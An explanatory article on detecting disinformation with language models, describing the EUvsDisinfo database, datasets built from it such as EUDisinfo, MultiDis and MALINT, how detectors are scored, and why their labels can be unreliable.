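# Detecting Disinformation and Manipulative News with Large Language Models, and the European Datasets Used to Test It

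## What is disinformation, and how can a language model look for it?

Disinformation detection means identifying news articles or social media posts that deliberately mislead the public. Fact-checkers and government analysts do this by hand. Over the past few years, researchers have tested whether a large language model (a program, such as GPT or Llama, that has learned from a very large amount of text how to respond to written input) can take over part of the job, since it can process thousands of articles in many languages at little cost. Many of the tests use European material, especially articles that EU staff have collected and rebutted in a public database called EUvsDisinfo. To interpret a model's score, readers need to know what the researchers asked it to find and what information they gave it.

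### Disinformation and its neighbours

Many researchers have adopted the definition in the European Commission's *A multi-dimensional approach to disinformation* (2018), a report by 39 experts from the press, universities, online platforms and civil society. It defines disinformation as "false, inaccurate, or misleading information" that is "designed, presented and promoted to intentionally cause public harm or for profit". The definition excludes satire and parody. It also excludes defamation, hate speech and incitement to violence, which existing law already covers. The experts rejected the phrase "fake news", partly because much of the material mixes invention with fact and partly because politicians had used the phrase to dismiss coverage they disliked. The Commission's 2020 European Democracy Action Plan uses a somewhat looser definition, in which an intention to deceive or to secure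 political gain is enough and public harm need only be possible.

The experts' definition of disinformation covers both the text and the people behind it. Only the part about the people distinguishes disinformation from misinformation, which the same experts describe as misleading or inaccurate information that people share without recognising it as such. A website that invents a story about poisoned vaccines to sell advertising produces disinformation, but a man who believes the story and sends it to his sister spreads misinformation. Because the words are identical in both cases, it is difficult for a detector that has only the text to tell them apart.

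Computer scientists often drop the distinction between misinformation and disinformation. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "misinformation" for false or misleading information whatever the intent. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists published definitions that disagree on whether intent matters. A "misinformation detector" in one paper and a "disinformation detector" in another may therefore do the same thing.

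Propaganda is a wider idea than disinformation. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, defines propaganda as the systematic manipulation of public opinion to win support for the interests of whoever deploys it. This definition doesn't require falsehood. A propagandist can use only true facts and choose which to stress and which to leave out, a practice that communication scholars call framing.

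EU bodies have meanwhile moved towards a term that describes conduct. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service and the publisher of EUvsDisinfo, proposed "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) in *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021). FIMI is a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actors can be states, other groups or their proxies. Examples include fake accounts, forged letters, sham news sites and the harassment of critics. Hénin (2023), writing for EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that investigates disinformation campaigns, notes that some disinformation is not FIMI and that FIMI includes more than disinformation. A domestic party that knowingly spreads a lie is engaged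 in disinformation but not FIMI. FIMI can also involve accurate stories, as when a foreign agency promotes one through a network of fake accounts. The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025), the EU's strategy for protecting elections and public debate, names both threats together.

Even investigators who can trace accounts and web domains find it hard to establish who is behind a text. EEAS (2026) counted 540 FIMI incidents in 2025, involving some 10,500 channels, and attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China, leaving about two thirds attributed to neither. A model given only the article has much less evidence, so in practice researchers ask it a narrower question.

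### Four questions about one paragraph

Here is an invented piece of news.

> Heating bills in Harnfeld have tripled since Brussels cut the town off from Russian gas. The glassworks, which employed four hundred people, closed in March. Moscow has found other customers. The officials who dreamed up this suicidal policy are still heating their offices.

Suppose that bills in Harnfeld really rose by 40% and that the glassworks did close in March.

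Then the word "tripled" is a false claim. The style doesn't reveal this, so a reader needs the utility's figures to catch it. Other parts, such as the claim that the policy is suicidal, are opinions that records can't prove or disprove.

Another approach is to ask which narrative, or recurring storyline shared by many separate articles, a text repeats. The example paragraph repeats the narrative that sanctions on Russia only hurt Europe. Tonneau and colleagues made this narrative checkable by rewording it as a question: "Do sanctions against Russia primarily harm the economy and population of the EU?" The answer for the example paragraph would still be yes if its figure were corrected to 40%. The study's coders also answered yes for a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and act as a "boomerang" on Europe. That label applies only to the commentary,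 not to the newspaper. A text can therefore support a narrative the Kremlin favours without meeting the experts' definition of disinformation, since an honest columnist may hold the same opinion.

Persuasion techniques appear in a text's wording. "Suicidal" is loaded language, and the last sentence attacks the officials' reputation without arguing about gas. Researchers usually work from a fixed list of such techniques. Honest writers use them too. For example, an editorial that calls a famine monstrous contains loaded language.

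Now put the same material into a different article:

> At a rally in Harnfeld on Saturday, the candidate told supporters that heating bills had tripled and called the sanctions "suicidal". The town's utility puts the rise at 40%.

The text still contains the false figure, the storyline and the loaded word, but the journalist endorses none of them. Whether a text endorses a narrative or only reports it is therefore a separate question, and both people and models sometimes get it wrong.

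Datasets differ in which of these they record, so a model's good score on one is weak evidence of how it would do on the others. Tonneau and colleagues report that the test set for the 2023 round of SemEval, a series of public competitions in language processing, marks framing and persuasion techniques in news. The 2025 round assigns articles to narratives. The dataset drawn from EUvsDisinfo labels disinformation, and *SWARM* labels endorsement.

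### What the detectors have to go on

Trained classifiers are the oldest approach still in wide use. Researchers take a fairly small language model, such as BERT or the multilingual XLM-R, and show it articles with their correct labels. The model turns each article into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the model's weights whenever the probability is wrong. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, trained their classifiers on 770 English news articles, used another 330 to choose settings and kept 500 for the test.

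A classifier of this kind uses only the text, and often only the start of it. Tonneau and colleagues ran XLM-R on the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the articles in Modzelewski and colleagues' collection average 963 words. The bigger worry is that a classifier can learn any feature that separates the labels. If all the disinformation examples come from three websites, it may learn to recognize the house style of those websites. Such a feature is called a shortcut. Wei and colleagues warn that training can build in the biases of the particular dataset, and *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026), a paper on reading truth signals from a model's internal activity, adds that such detectors transfer poorly to new subjects and kinds of claim.

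Zero-shot prompting needs no labelled examples. The researcher writes an instruction, pastes in the article and takes the model's reply as the label. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) prompted various GPT and Mistral models to list which of 14 propaganda techniques an article contains, one per line, or to return "no propaganda detected". Tonneau and colleagues gave their models one yes/no question about a narrative and up to 12,000 characters of the document. Zero-shot prompting is cheap and takes minutes to set up. However, according to *Latent Fact-Checking*, a small change in the prompt's wording can greatly change accuracy on the same claims, and models often produce plausible but unfounded justifications.

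A large model has absorbed facts in training that a small classifier mostly lacks. Those facts stop at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. If the Harnfeld glassworks closed after that date, the model will not know about it from training. Articles from before the cutoff can make a test unreliable, because the model may have been trained on them or on the fact-checks that debunked them. Modzelewski and colleagues therefore scored articles from before and after each model's cutoff separately.

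Prompting in several steps makes the model write out intermediate work before the verdict. The common version, chain-of-thought prompting, asks for reasoning first. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right. The second prompt in *Unmasking Propaganda* has the model name each technique and then explain it, so the explanation cannot affect the name the model has already written.

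Modzelewski and colleagues separated the analysis of intent from the verdict. Their model first received the article with descriptions of five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions and promoting anti-scientific views, and answered yes or no to each with a reason. A second prompt gave it the article again, its own analysis, and a warning that the text might hide malicious intent, and asked whether the article was disinformation. Across five English test sets and five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, the extra step raised the average F1 score (explained below) modestly, from 0.716 to 0.778. The step gave the models a list of things to look for but no new facts about the events in the article.

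Only retrieved evidence brings in outside facts. A search engine or database supplies documents, the program adds them to the prompt with the article or claim, and the model judges the article or claim against them. Wei and colleagues describe elaborate versions in which one model breaks the text into claims, another searches, and a third weighs the search results.

Researchers can measure how much each source of information helps, at least for single claims. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models, released between 2024 and early 2025, more than 6,000 statements that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on its six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". From memory alone, the standard models reached a macro-F1 (explained below) of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, while random guessing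 among six labels gives at most about 0.17. Models that reason at length before answering did hardly better, and live web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were available online. When the researchers added the three, six or nine closest matches from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles to the prompt, GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose to 0.90.

That last figure gives little idea of how a model would do on claims that nobody has checked yet, which is the usual situation with fresh news. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the article about the very statement under test, so the model only had to find the right summary and copy its rating. This method is useful when an old falsehood is repeated. Open web search has a different weakness, because whoever writes the disinformation can also write the evidence. The EEAS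 reports that operators now flood the internet with false material to influence language models' answers.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector goes through 1,000 articles, of which 100 are disinformation. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Credible | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged articles that should have been flagged, here 60 of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share the detector flags of all the articles it should flag, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which is why it is used. A detector that flagged all 1,000 articles would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those two numbers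 is 0.55, but the F1 score is 0.18.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all articles it gets right, is 0.90, the same as that of a detector that never flags anything. Tonneau and colleagues found a real case of this problem with SetFit, a method for training a classifier on few examples. Its accuracy was 0.85, but only 18% of their documents supported a propaganda narrative, and SetFit found just 44% of those.

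Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. In the table, the credible class has an F1 of 0.94, which makes the macro-F1 0.74. Some papers prefer weighted F1, which weights each class by its size and is 0.90 here. The same detector on the same articles can therefore have an F1 of 0.55, 0.74 or 0.90, depending on the version used. A detector that flags nothing still has a macro-F1 of 0.47.

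The mix of articles affects a detector's scores as much as the formula does. When the same detector, which catches 60% of disinformation and wrongly flags one credible article in fifteen, is tested on 500 articles of each kind, its precision rises to 0.90 and its F1 for disinformation rises from 0.55 to 0.72. The test sets that Modzelewski and colleagues used range from 21% to 55% disinformation.

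## What is EUvsDisinfo, and what does the dataset built from it contain?

The EUvsDisinfo database lists only stories that its staff judge to be pro-Kremlin disinformation. In March 2015, the European Council asked the EU's foreign policy chief for a plan against Russia's disinformation campaigns. The EEAS then set up the East StratCom Task Force, a communications team, and EUvsDisinfo became its flagship project. According to the EEAS's *Questions and Answers about the East StratCom Task Force*, the team had sixteen full-time staff in March 2021, with backgrounds in communications, journalism and the social sciences.

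### How a story becomes a case

The task force's contractors mainly monitor media outlets controlled and financed by the Russian state. The monitoring covers 15 languages, according to the German government's page *Disinformation as a weapon*. The EEAS says that the weekly newsletter based on this monitoring, the *Disinformation Review*, is not an official EU position because the monitoring is "selective". When the database passed 17,000 cases, the project called them "The Tip of the Iceberg" in the title of an article, which European Security reposted as *17 000*. The database is therefore a collection of examples that cannot be used to estimate how common disinformation is, and a story missing from it may still be false.

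The task force uses the definition in the EU's 2018 Action Plan against Disinformation, which is close to that of the Commission's experts and explicitly excludes "clearly identified partisan news and commentary". The disclaimer in EUvsDisinfo's *Figure of the Week* (2020) sets a lower bar. There, a case is a message that gives a "partial, distorted, or false depiction of reality" and spreads key pro-Kremlin messages. A listing doesn't necessarily mean that the outlet has ties to the Kremlin or that it meant to deceive anyone. So the verdict leaves out motive, which is an essential part of the formal definitions. Researchers who turn the cases into training data usually drop this qualification and simply label the articles "disinformation". (Some outlets have also contested their listing.)

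Every case page contains a short summary of the story, links to the articles that carried it and to archived copies, and a rebuttal with links to the sources that staff relied on. Staff also record the date, language, countries, keywords and outlet. For example, EUvsDisinfo (2019) filed a claim that Washington stages coups against left-wing leaders in Latin America under the outlet South Front, the countries Bolivia, Venezuela and the US, and the keywords "Protest", "Colour revolutions" and "Conspiracy".

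One case can cover many articles. A case page shown in *Comparative Analysis of Engagement, Themes, and Causality of Ukraine-Related Debunks and Disinformation* (2022) concerns the claim that Kyiv was preparing a chemical attack in the city of Yuzhne on Easter eve to blame the Russian army. EUvsDisinfo staff found the story on at least eight Arabic-language sites, including RT's Arabic service, the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Masry Al-Youm* and Al-Manar, the broadcaster of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. They responded that there is no evidence for the claim and that it repeats an old pro-Kremlin narrative about false-flag attacks. This rebuttal is reasonable, but it does not directly disprove the claim, as a utility's figures could disprove a claim that a heating bill had tripled.

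The database had more than 7,000 cases by December 2019, and Euromaidan Press' *EU vs Disinfo registered 7,000 pro-Kremlin disinformation cases* (2019) reported that 40% of them targeted Ukraine. It passed 8,000 in April 2020, when the staff were adding about 60 a week, and 11,000 in spring 2021. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025), in *PCoT*, counted 18,464 on 11 February 2025, and the same team's later paper, on malicious intent, gives 19,455 for 2 October 2025. Between those two counts, the database grew by about 30 cases a week, half the April 2020 rate. If that pace has held, the total will be a little over 21,000 by the end of 2026. The slowdown could just as easily reflect a change in monitoring as in the amount of disinformation.

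### From cases to 18,249 articles

A database of disinformation cases isn't enough to train or test a detector, which also needs ordinary articles for comparison. *EUvsDisinfo* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024), a paper and dataset that share the project's name but were made without its team, takes both kinds of article from the project's case pages. The disinformation articles come from the links beside each summary, and the trustworthy ones come from the links in the rebuttal.

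A case from July 2025, too late for the dataset, concerns a claim by the German-language edition of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites, that Ukraine's leadership sells children abroad. The staff's rebuttal has ten links to outside sources. Five lead to news outlets (Reuters, the *Kyiv Independent*, Meduza, *Foreign Policy* and Radio Free Europe), and five lead to the European Parliament, the International Criminal Court, the United Nations, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Six more links lead to earlier EUvsDisinfo cases. The method of Leite and colleagues would turn this page into one disinformation article in German and up to five trustworthy articles in English, and discard the rest.

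They used Diffbot, a commercial machine-learning service, to extract the article text from each linked page, and searched the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, for pages that were no longer online. They then filtered the results.

| Step | Pages |
|---|---|
| Collected from all links | 35,839 |
| Removed: the site is not a news outlet | 12,875 |
| Removed: error messages, log-in prompts, paywalls, and texts under 700 characters | 4,048 |
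| Removed: links in sentences that refer to other fact-checks | 667 |
| Kept | 18,249 |

The first filter keeps the two classes comparable. Without it, a detector could score well by learning that court documents and encyclopedia entries are never disinformation.

Of the articles that remain, 10,682 (59%) are disinformation and 7,567 (41%) are trustworthy. They date from 6 January 2015 to 1 August 2023, are in 42 languages, and average 6,346 characters. The 508 topics, about four per article, come from the EUvsDisinfo staff's own keywords. The Russian state outlets Sputnik and RT together published 27% of the disinformation articles. The largest sources of trustworthy articles are Reuters, the BBC and the *Guardian*. Leite and colleagues count 1,187 publishers of disinformation and 1,759 of trustworthy articles. These add up to their total of 2,946, so no publisher appears in both classes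 and a model could do well by recognising outlets.

Articles in the dataset are labelled "trustworthy" because an EUvsDisinfo rebuttal cites them. Leite and colleagues tested this label by checking the 350 links in the rebuttals of 30 randomly chosen cases to see whether any led to disinformation. Some links looked suspicious, such as those after the words "see similar cases", but all of these led to other debunking articles, by EUvsDisinfo or by groups such as Bellingcat. The check is good evidence that the trustworthy class doesn't contain propaganda. It doesn't establish that each article is accurate, or that it deals with the same claim as the disinformation article it is paired with, because a rebuttal may cite an article only for background.

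EUvsDisinfo's staff write their rebuttals in English and mostly cite English sources, whatever the language of the story, as the July 2025 case shows. This is probably why only 6% of the dataset's English articles are disinformation, while most of its Russian articles are.

### Collecting the texts again

News articles are under copyright, so Leite and colleagues don't distribute them. The public record, *EUvsDisinfo* (2024), provides a list of web addresses and software for downloading the pages, which users need to rebuild the dataset. It includes a warning that some pages may have disappeared or changed.

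This weakens comparisons between studies. A team that rebuilds the dataset in 2026 will get fewer articles than Leite and colleagues had, and Diffbot may extract different text as the service changes. If an outlet has since corrected its article, the old label now applies to different text. EUvsDisinfo keeps archived copies of the disinformation articles, whereas its rebuttals link to live pages, so the trustworthy class could shrink faster. However, EU sanctions have restricted access to RT and Sputnik since 2022, so European researchers could lose part of the disinformation class. Either change would alter the mix of articles and therefore the F1 score of an unchanged detector.

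Datasets built from the same database can differ widely in size. For *Narratives at Conflict*, Sinelnik and Hovy (2024) downloaded the database's disinformation articles in four languages, covering January 2015 to May 2023. After dropping social media posts and texts under 300 characters, they had 476 articles in Italian and 405 in French. Leite and colleagues, covering almost the same period, have 103 in Italian and 292 in French, including trustworthy articles. Stricter filters must explain part of the gap, but it is unclear how much.

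In the second study, a 2026 paper on malicious intent, Modzelewski and colleagues used about 3,000 texts from what they describe as the dataset of Leite and colleagues. They took about 500 in each of six languages, including German and Polish. But Leite and colleagues list only 313 German and 147 Polish articles, so at least some of the texts must come from a larger or differently filtered collection. Papers that name the same dataset can therefore test their models on different articles.

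### Reading the baseline scores

Leite and colleagues also trained four classifiers on their articles as baselines for later research. They first excluded languages with fewer than 25 articles and languages in which one class made up more than 95% of the articles. That left 14,063 articles in 14 languages. Arabic, one of the five most common languages in the dataset, was excluded.

The researchers used a tenth of the articles to choose each model's settings and divided the rest into ten parts. They trained each model on nine parts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every part had served as the test set. They calculated the macro-F1 for each language and averaged the 14 results. The first row of this table was calculated from the published class shares and added for comparison.

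| Program | What it does | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | Ignores the text | 0.44 |
| Naive Bayes | Adds up how typical each word is of each class | 0.61 |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Finds the widest gap between the classes, using word counts | 0.77 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual language model, trained further on the articles | 0.82 |
| mBERT | Multilingual version of BERT, trained further on the articles | 0.83 |

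The English part of the dataset has 6,546 articles, of which about 390 are disinformation. A program that labelled every article "credible" would be right 94% of the time. Its precision on the credible class would be 0.94 and its recall would be 1, because it would miss no credible articles. The F1 for that class would be 2 × 0.94 × 1 / (0.94 + 1), or 0.969. The F1 for the disinformation class would be 0, because the program would never find any. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, would be about 0.485.

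Naive Bayes had thousands of English articles to learn from, but its macro-F1 in English was 0.49, essentially no better than that of the program that ignores the text. Its accuracy could still have been around 94%. A coin toss on the English articles would give a macro-F1 of about 0.38, not 0.5.

mBERT's average of 0.83 is a large improvement on 0.44, but the SVM reached 0.77 with word counts alone. Those counts record how often an article uses "regime" or "Reuters" but not the order of the words, so the SVM can't use them to work out what the article claims. Its score suggests that much of the difference between the two classes lies in vocabulary, which can reflect the topic or the outlet as well as any deceit. The researchers balanced the ten parts by language and class, but they don't describe keeping articles from the same outlet or the same case together. A model may therefore have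 trained on one site's version of the Yuzhne story and been tested on another's.

The averaging gives a lot of weight to very small samples. English and Russian make up 88% of the articles but only two of the 14 scores. The other twelve languages share 1,692 articles, and Finnish, with 30, counts as much as English. With so few articles, one or two mistakes can change a language's score a lot. The 0.01 gap between mBERT and XLM-R is therefore too small to mean anything, and Leite and colleagues note that the two models' scores largely overlap in most languages.

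All four are trained classifiers. The paper has no results for large language models, so it doesn't show whether one could do the task from instructions alone.

### EUDisinfo and other uses of the database

To test that, researchers need articles that the language models haven't already seen. The Leite dataset ends in August 2023, before the knowledge cutoffs of many models. For their 2025 paper, Modzelewski and colleagues therefore went back to the database and built EUDisinfo, a set of about 400 English articles published in 2024 or later. Of these, 67.1% are credible and 32.9% are disinformation. The team used EUvsDisinfo's verdicts instead of labelling the articles itself, so any mistakes in the database carry over.

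The first of EUDisinfo's two weaknesses is its small size. The test set in *ExTax* (2026), a study of a detector that explains its verdicts, has 359 articles from EUDisinfo, 118 of them disinformation. If a detector finds 80% of those 118, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so small differences between detectors on this set may be due to chance.

The second weakness is that the dataset becomes less useful for testing newer models. The five models in the 2025 paper, including GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, had training cutoffs before the articles came out. A model with a cutoff in 2025 or 2026 may have trained on the articles and on EUvsDisinfo's rebuttals of them. For such a model, EUDisinfo has the same problem as the dataset it was meant to improve on, and researchers would have to collect a new set from recent cases.

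Other researchers use the database to study propaganda itself. *A Few Observations About State-Centric Online Propaganda* (Ruohonen, 2021) counts which countries the cases from 2015 to early 2021 discuss. Russia, Ukraine and the United States came up most often, and within Europe, Germany and Poland. Ruohonen calls the results tentative. Because the monitoring is selective, the counts partly reflect where the staff and their contractors looked.

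Sinelnik and Hovy used their 8,059 articles, in Russian, French, Spanish and Italian, to compare how Russian campaigns frame the same events for different audiences. They concluded that the framing varies consistently with the readers' language. EUvsDisinfo helped by putting articles that tell the same story in one case, even when they are in different languages, but only 389 of the articles were grouped this way. The researchers matched the others by comparing keywords across languages, among articles published within four weeks of each other.

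The enlarged version of *PolyglotFakeFacts* (Ciobanu, 2026) uses EUvsDisinfo differently, taking its fake articles from outlets that EUvsDisinfo has flagged. It has 10,206 articles in 18 languages, each with an English translation, split almost evenly between fake and real news. Selecting fake articles by outlet is a significant departure from EUvsDisinfo's own approach, because the EEAS insists that its staff assess the message and not the messenger. For example, *Al-Masry Al-Youm* is on the page for the Yuzhne case because it carried one false story, which is no reason to treat the rest of the newspaper's reporting as fake.

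## Who decides what counts as disinformation in these datasets, and how reliable are the labels?

A detector's score measures how often it agrees with the people who labelled the test articles. If a label is wrong, a detector that classifies the article correctly is marked wrong. Researchers obtain labels in three ways. Some judge an outlet and apply the verdict to everything it publishes. Others use fact-checkers' published verdicts on particular stories, and a few ask trained readers to label every article. Judging outlets is the cheapest method, and reading every article is the slowest.

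### Judging the outlet

Labeling articles by outlet requires only a list of websites, so datasets labeled this way can be very large. ISOT Fake News, one of the English datasets on which Modzelewski and colleagues tested their prompts in 2025, has more than 44,000 articles. The truthful ones come from reputable sources and the fake ones from sites that PolitiFact flagged. The enlarged *PolyglotFakeFacts* is also labeled by outlet.

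Labelling by outlet mislabels some articles, because unreliable sites also print football results and good newspapers sometimes get a story badly wrong. It can also let a classifier predict the labels from an article's subject or date, because the sites cover different subjects and were most active in different months. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, looked for this problem in a collection of 75 datasets. They tested how well a simple classifier could predict the labels from either the 40 most frequent words in a dataset or only the publication dates. On ISOT, both versions did far better than guessing, so a classifier trained on ISOT could score well and still be useless on next month's news. Zero-shot prompting mostly avoids this problem, but the labels themselves can still be wrong.

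### Adopting a published verdict

The dataset of Leite and colleagues and the smaller EUDisinfo take their disinformation labels from EUvsDisinfo's case pages. These labels are more precise than labels based on the outlet, because someone has looked at the particular story. However, the verdicts are sometimes wrong, and they usually concern one claim, though the datasets apply them to the whole article.

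The best-known errors concern three Dutch publishers with articles in the EUvsDisinfo database: the regional newspaper *De Gelderlander*, the blog GeenStijl and the news site The Post Online. They sued in February 2018, and the journalism institute Poynter (2018) reported that they wanted a correction and a penalty of €20,000 for every day the accusations stayed online. *The problems with EU measures against fake news*, by their lawyers Jurjens and van den Brink (2018), describes the objections to the articles. EUvsDisinfo staff faulted one article for giving no supporting facts, although it contained many links to authoritative sources. They said another, which reported on a political discussion and quoted several people who criticised Ukraine, was "aimed only at worsening the image of Ukraine".

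Jurjens and van den Brink represented the outlets, so their account is partisan. But on 8 March 2018 the task force published a notice acknowledging that it had "wrongly included" all three articles. *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (Schenk, 2018) reprints the notice in full. The task force promised better internal procedures and invited readers to report other mistakes through an online form, but it didn't explain what had gone wrong. If the lawyers' description is accurate, the article about the discussion is an example of the Harnfeld rally problem, because staff treated a report of what people said as an endorsement of it.

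That week the Dutch parliament passed an amended motion, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Kwint en Yesilgöz-Zegerius* (2018). Kwint and Yesilgöz-Zegerius argued in it that no government institution, national or European, should label the free press's work as fake news, and they asked the cabinet to press for the closure of EUvsDisinfo. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, had supported the project but gave way, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cabinet to lobby Brussels to abolish ‘fake news’ watchdog* (2018).

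The campaign to close the site failed. In June 2018, Ollongren told parliament that the Netherlands was the only EU country that wanted it closed (Dutch Interior Ministry, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2018). In a second letter in October, the ministry reported that other governments sympathised with the Dutch concern for press freedom, but also thought that the task forces did good work and should become more professional. The Dutch cabinet still considered the site unsuitable for its purpose, but now sought a change in the task forces' mandate.

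The three withdrawn cases are less than 0.1% of the database, which held around 4,000 entries by 2018 according to the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press (2018). Someone training a model on the database can't treat that share as an error rate, because nobody had checked a random sample. These errors came to light because the publishers noticed the listings and hired lawyers. Leite and colleagues did check 30 cases, but they looked at the links in the rebuttals, not at whether the verdicts were right. The way cases are collected has also changed. According to Euromaidan Press, volunteers found the early suspect articles and sent them in for verification, whereas the task force now pays contractors to monitor the media.

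### What the verdict means

The standard that EUvsDisinfo staff applied is a bigger problem than their occasional errors. Under the site's criteria, quoted in European Interest's report on the Dutch dispute, staff could list coverage because the facts showed it to be false, or because it was "in line with identified pro-Kremlin disinformation messaging". An article could meet the second criterion without containing a false statement. Jurjens and van den Brink give the example of a 2016 opinion piece that EUvsDisinfo listed, in which the American politician Ron Paul argued that the fight against fake news was a war on free speech. That is an opinion, which no record could prove or disprove.

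The EEAS's disclaimer about outlets' motives and ties may limit the damage to a publisher's reputation, but it doesn't address the problem of opinions being labelled as disinformation. The task force's current definition excludes partisan commentary, but it dates from the action plan that the EU was still drafting in October 2018. The articles in Leite and colleagues' dataset go back to January 2015, so some of the labels probably reflect the older criteria.

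Academics have also objected to the way staff summarise articles. *COVID-19 Disinformation*, a pair of short reports by researchers from the project Reframing Russia, found that EUvsDisinfo had misrepresented some Russian media coverage of the pandemic. The researchers criticised omissions and the rewording of single sentences from an article as headlines and summaries. They warned that the task force was in danger of becoming a source of disinformation itself.

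Such summaries can mislead a model's developers even though the datasets contain the original articles, not the summaries. Where a summary exaggerates an article's claims, the label fits the summary, but the detector is given the article. A model that finds nothing wrong with the article is then marked wrong, though it may be right. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Readers who know the language could do so by comparing the summary with the full text in a few hundred randomly chosen cases.

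Even if the database had no errors, it would by design cover only pro-Kremlin stories. Leite and colleagues state that pro-Western disinformation is outside the scope of their dataset, so a false story that favors Kyiv would never appear in their disinformation class. Since every article in that class repeats a pro-Kremlin message, training on the dataset does not teach a classifier the difference between "false" and "pro-Kremlin". Leite and colleagues distinguish their dataset from a 2023 collection that labels articles as pro-Western or pro-Kremlin in stance. The two sets of labels are meant to record different things, but a model trained on either could learn much the same thing. To test this, researchers would need false articles with a pro-Western slant and accurate articles that are sympathetic to Moscow.

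### Reading every article

Expert readers can judge an article that no one has debunked yet. Modzelewski and colleagues used this approach for MultiDis, a 2025 dataset of 1,922 English articles. They picked 44 sources to get enough reliable and unreliable material, and a group of experts rated each source as reliable, unreliable or mixed. The annotators didn't see these ratings. This removes one reason to judge an article by its source's reputation, but an annotator who recognises an outlet's style could still do so.

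The team sorted the articles into eight topics taken from an EU DisinfoLab report, which was based on expert studies from 20 countries. The largest topic is the war in Ukraine and its refugees, with 361 articles. Others include health, climate and energy, and migration. So MultiDis, unlike the sets drawn from EUvsDisinfo, includes plenty of disinformation unrelated to the Kremlin.

After three days of training, a less experienced annotator and a supervisor each read every article independently. The supervisor then compared the two readings, discussed any differences and gave the final label. A senior fact-checker helped with the hardest cases. Modzelewski and colleagues followed almost the same procedure for MALINT, the 2026 collection of 1,600 English articles on malicious intent. Their guidelines describe the less experienced annotator as a student. Because the supervisor provides one of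 the two readings and makes the final decision, the labels depend heavily on the supervisors' judgement.

The labels also depend on the definition of disinformation. The team quotes the Commission experts' definition in both sets of guidelines, but because annotators can usually only guess at an author's intention, it tells them to count any false or manipulative information as disinformation. By this rule, the man who innocently sends his sister the poisoned-vaccine story has spread disinformation. The team also reads the experts' definition as covering harmful satire, which the experts excluded.

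In MALINT, annotators who labelled an article as disinformation then recorded which of five malicious aims it served, and they could choose none. They chose at least one for about 36% of all articles. Disinformation makes up 36.5% of the dataset, so nearly every article in that class has a recorded malicious aim, although the disinformation label didn't require one. Perhaps all those articles were written to do harm, but readers who have just called an article disinformation may also find it easy to see a motive behind it.

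Annotators mainly looked for manipulation using known topics, techniques and narratives, which the guidelines call debunking, and checked individual facts as a supplement. Debunking can catch articles that mislead without stating anything false, but it also risks mislabelling honest commentators whose opinions happen to match a familiar narrative. The guidelines exempt opinions and unproven theories only if the author doesn't intend to mislead, so annotators again have to guess the author's motive.

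The intent categories build on MIPD, a 2024 Polish collection by some of the same researchers. Human annotators labelled all of MIPD for disinformation and intent, using nine categories of aims specific to Polish disinformation. Human coders also labelled *SWARM* and the SemEval news sets, but for narratives, framing or persuasion techniques. The main European sets with disinformation labels compare as follows.

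| Dataset | Unit | Languages | Size | Period | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUvsDisinfo dataset | News article | 42 | 18,249 | January 2015 to August 2023 | Published debunks |
| *Narratives at Conflict* | News article (disinformation only) | Russian, French, Spanish, Italian | 8,059 | January 2015 to May 2023 | Published debunks |
| EUDisinfo | News article | English | 359 in the test set | 2024 onwards | Published debunks |
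| MultiDis | News article | English | 1,922 | 2024 onwards, with some older articles | Expert reading |
| MALINT | News article | English | 1,600 | Before and after September 2024 | Expert reading |

MultiDis and MALINT may share articles. The same research project funded both, their guidelines match almost word for word, and they cover the same topics with a similar number of sources (44 and about 50). When the team tested its second prompting method, it kept the four other English test sets from the 2025 paper but replaced MultiDis with MALINT, which would make sense if MALINT were largely a relabelled version of MultiDis. The team presents MALINT as a new corpus and doesn't say whether any of its articles come from MultiDis. Both sets are public, but until someone compares them, it would be unwise to count good results on both as two independent successes.

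### How far the readers agreed

For MultiDis, two independent readers gave the same label to 86.78% of the articles. For MALINT, the readers agreed on 85.31% of the credibility labels and 65.19% of the intent labels. These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared directly with the chance-corrected figures that other projects often report.

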